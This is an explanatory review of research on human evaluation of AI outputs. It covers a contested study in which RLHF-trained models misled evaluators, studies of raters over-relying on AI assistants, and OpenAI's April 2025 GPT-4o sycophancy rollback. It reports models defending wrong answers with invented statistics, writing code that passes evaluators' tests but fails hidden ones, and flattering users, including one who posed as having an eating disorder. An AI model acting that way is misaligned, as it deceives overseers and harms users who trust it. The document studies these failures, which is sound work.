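The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known answers: answering a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. They recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more when they were right. The researchers compared the evaluators' judgments of the models' responses to the same 250 questions per task before and after RLHF. No evaluator saw a question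 twice.

| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the first case in the table, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't putting in less effort.

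The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

The paper passed peer review at a leading machine learning conference, but its main conclusion is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, December 2025). They argued that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They called their evidence "not comprehensive" because they had not repeated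 the other two experiments.

Even if the critique is right, evaluators with a few minutes and a reason to be careful accepted a large share of wrong answers, and accepted more from some models than from others. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces the more misleading models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language, such as unverified claims, but it did not measure whether evaluators were fooled.

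### A wider test in 2026

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study with Sophie Bridgers, has since moved to Sampura Research and led a larger project there. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting when a model is lying and deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. One of the senior authors, Konstantinos Voudouris, works at the UK AI Security Institute.

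Without help, a group of three raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. They often failed on different ones. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. If someone could always tell which of the two to believe, accuracy would rise to:

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

This is a ceiling rather than a realistic target, because some of the raters' correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which nobody could pick out in advance. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the raters and a model, most of them based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each setting after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the raters or the model alone, whichever was better. DeepMind's gain from hybridization did not carry over to this wider range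 of tasks.

Over-reliance did carry over. One assistant offered up to three possible answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers put them in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not just pick the answer with the highest confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all questions on which raters could correct Sonnet therefore dropped from 12.7% to about 7%. A second assistant, based on Gemini, divided each question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the rater. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. On one set of questions it had filled in 96% of the parts, which left raters little to do except approve them.

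This could lead raters to misjudge more unsafe plans. In one set of detailed plans, unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe ones. That fell to 81.2% with the first assistant and 84.9% with the second, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the changes. They also didn't test evidence-only assistance, which worked best at DeepMind, though they call it a promising place to start. The DeepMind study's most useful finding therefore still comes from only one task. The two findings of over-reliance also aren't fully independent, because Jain led both projects.

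Planted errors can also directly test whether raters rely too much on an assistant. For *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from Taiwanese universities first rated teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones that were too high or too low. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. OpenAI planted errors in the work under review, but these errors were in the advice, so an expert who moved towards a planted score was visibly deferring to the AI. A human data team could add such errors to ordinary campaigns with little disruption, provided that it removed the affected ratings before training.

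The UK AI Security Institute has so far contributed to this field mainly through its research agenda and funding. Its Alignment Project, whose agenda covers assistance for raters, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. UK AISI said then that the project's funding totaled £27 million. Irving, writing on behalf of the institute's debate research, hoped for more experiments with human participants. He thought earlier oversight experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect one of the main problems with debate, which is that a dishonest argument can be so tangled that nobody can find the flaw.

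### Who ran the experiments

| Study | Who ran it | Who judged | Source of the right answers | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | An alignment team at OpenAI | ChatGPT's usual raters | Planted bugs | Methods and rating forms, not the data |
| Jain and colleagues | Researchers at Google DeepMind | Prolific raters | Labels from high-quality raters | Methods |
| Wen and colleagues | University researchers, with co-authors at Anthropic | Upwork freelancers and students | Answer keys and software tests | Methods and code |
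| Shi and colleagues | Sampura Research, with university and UK AISI co-authors | Prolific raters | Expert labels and curated answer keys | Methods and rating platform, not the ratings |

All four studies address a general question about human judgment, compare conditions and have some independent check on the raters. DeepMind's check is the weakest, because the labels it treated as correct came from other people doing much the same task. The studies differ most in openness. Wen and colleagues published their code, which allowed others to find the bugs in it. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine CriticGPT's results as closely, because the company kept the data private.

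The scalable oversight team within Superalignment, OpenAI's alignment group at the time, carried out the OpenAI study. McAleese and colleagues thanked the company's human data team "for much support", so that team helped with the experiment but did not lead it. The researchers also did a good deal of what a human data team does. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe ran much of the data collection, and McAleese built the interface that raters used.

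At DeepMind, Jain and colleagues built on earlier work by a "Rater Assist team", whose research they said Irving and Jonathan Uesato had led. They did not say which part of the company the team belonged to. Jain and Bridgers also co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety, which places them close to its alignment researchers. Their study, like OpenAI's, tested how interventions affect the quality of raters' work. OpenAI's advertisement for a Human-AI Interaction Specialist listed such testing among the job's duties.

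Neither lab's paper lists its authors' degrees, so it is hard to say how much training in behavioral science the experimenters had. DeepMind's study draws heavily on research in human-computer interaction. Jain and colleagues argue that getting better reasoning from a rater is fundamentally a human-computer interaction problem, and that alignment researchers should work more closely with that field. Shi and colleagues show one risk of running such studies outside the usual institutions. They acknowledged that they had no ethics review, did not set up an explicit consent procedure, and did not warn participants about the content, although some of the tasks involved deception and potentially harmful actions.

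## When approval ratings misled: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The raters in the experiments on assistance were trying to find the right answer. Chatbot users usually have no known answer to check a reply against, so they mostly click thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on whether they liked it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, trained partly on these clicks, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

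Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit its evaluators' quirks rather than improve its answers.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more complicated explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

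OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' clicks score the flattering one 2 points higher. The honest answer wins by 0.7 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but loses by 0.2 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal in a similar way, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report removing one change at a time, so the clicks probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

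OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, seemed to like it. Neither check tracked sycophancy specifically. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

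OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

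OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let some users opt in to testing models early, and to explain known limitations when it announces an update. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. By 2 May it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It later advertised for a research engineer to find new ways of capturing and weighting explicit feedback, which is consistent with these promises but doesn't prove that OpenAI kept them. The promise to block releases is especially hard for outsiders to check, because they may never hear of a model that OpenAI held back.

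### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A rating records whether a user likes an answer when they click, but the answer's consequences may come later. A user who asks about an angry message to their sister may enjoy hearing that it is brave and honest, and click thumbs-up. If they send the message and regret it the next morning, the thumbs-up is still in the data.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training widens this gap between approval and benefit. In an idealized form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

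new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, training with β = 5 raises the share of agreeing answers to 41%, and β = 10 raises it to 65%, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement.

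The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If it had agreed in only 1% of its answers, β = 10 would have raised that to 7%.

If raters share a taste for agreement, collecting more ratings does not average it out. The same is true of the preference for web links among Anthropic's early raters. The problem remained even when Shapira and colleagues assumed unlimited preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can also push raters in the same direction. A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI either, because it would only have measured more precisely how many people liked the model.

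Even so, training does not always produce a flattering model when most ratings favour flattery. Suppose the model can write ten corrections. Nine are clumsy, and raters prefer the flattering answer to each of them 60% of the time. The tenth is excellent, and raters prefer it to the flattering answer 99% of the time. Relative to flattery, the clumsy corrections score −0.4 each and the excellent one scores +4.6. The average is about +0.1, so training would favour correction. A human data team could therefore help by making sure that raters see well-written corrections.

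Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

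They also suspected that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds a mistaken belief may reward an answer that shares it. The conjecture fits ChatGPT's thumbs ratings well, but the researchers did not test it.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Anthropic had published a warning about this problem a year and a half before the update, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data for Anthropic's early assistant. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, then tested how well these features predicted the raters' choices.

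The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, they paired an answer that explained the mistake with one that convincingly agreed with it. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately severe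 by selecting each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

But agreement is often the right response, as when a user is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often the less agreeable one. The last column shows the gap between these two rates for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

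| Data | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early assistant | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

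The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was strong when the user's moral claim was invalid. That dataset is the one most like ChatGPT's feedback clicks, because ordinary users cast the votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the results differ partly because the projects asked for judgments in different ways. The projects also used different conversations and models, so an experiment testing this explanation would have to hold those constant.

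The study also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

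These results are a good reason to check example answers as carefully as ratings. They don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the model was less sycophantic before OpenAI's update, and the thumbs ratings came from users rather than from the datasets used to train the open models. How sycophancy is measured may also explain some of the conflicting findings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because a user's opinion influences it strongly or because its preference for the original answer was weak, and that training mostly affects the second.

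### Flattery from the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured approval and its possible harms in the same people. The team included a Stanford psychologist. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse their actions or not.

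People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective, fair or honest.

The experiments compared flattering replies with replies that disapproved of the user's actions, with no neutral reply, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a love of flattery. Nobody had independently established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what people did later. Still, a company that looked only at the quality ratings would have picked the flattering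 chatbot without learning that it made people less willing to make up with the other person.

Ratings of conversations with Claude are more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. When the distortion seemed to have actually occurred, approval was well below average for values and actions, but above average for beliefs about reality. This may be because people can come to regret something they did but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold.

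### What behavioral experts could have added

None of these studies tested whether behavioral expertise would have prevented the GPT-4o release, so the suggestions here are inferences.

OpenAI treated a thumbs-up partly as a sign of a good answer. A measurement expert could have tested that assumption by showing the same feedback on an essay to its author and to other readers. If authors approved of praise much more often than other readers did, the thumbs-up would be measuring something besides quality. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on models, which gave more positive feedback on the same text when a user claimed to have written it or to like it.

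OpenAI could look for regrets by asking a random sample of users to rate the same answer immediately, a day later and a month later. This would fit its promise to value long-term satisfaction, but it would be slow, and many users wouldn't reply. The ratings of Claude also suggest that later ratings would reveal bad decisions better than false beliefs.

A rating form could ask separately whether an answer was pleasant and whether it was accurate. This might not be enough, since Cheng's participants saw flattery as objective. It would be safer to have someone other than the user judge accuracy, with access to sources. The crowd workers in Sharma's experiment were not the users who held the misconceptions, but without sources they still sometimes chose the flattering answer.

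Experts could also have helped write a rule for when testers' doubts should delay a release. Suppose that ten testers work independently, and that each has a 30% chance of noticing a real problem and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model. A rule that requires two complaints for a delay would then delay 85% of the flawed models and 9% of the sound ones. The company could use the delay to run a targeted test rather than cancel the release. OpenAI promised to take qualitative warnings more seriously, but it did not say how many would be enough to delay a release. It also didn't say how many testers had doubts about GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether this rule would have caught the problem.

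### What is not known about the human data team

OpenAI does not mention the human data team in either of its accounts. The team may have designed the thumbs signal, warned against it or had nothing to do with it. OpenAI described the people who tested the model by hand as experienced model designers but did not say what they had studied. It wrote that "we" decided to launch, without naming who made the decision.

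The A/B test has only one of the four marks of research, because it compared two versions of the model. OpenAI ran it for a single release, did not check users' approval against any independent measure, and published no data for outsiders to examine.

OpenAI said it had people researching mirroring, in which a model imitates its user, and emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Hiring more psychologists for the human data team would not have fixed this unless the people who approved releases had to consider the psychologists' findings.
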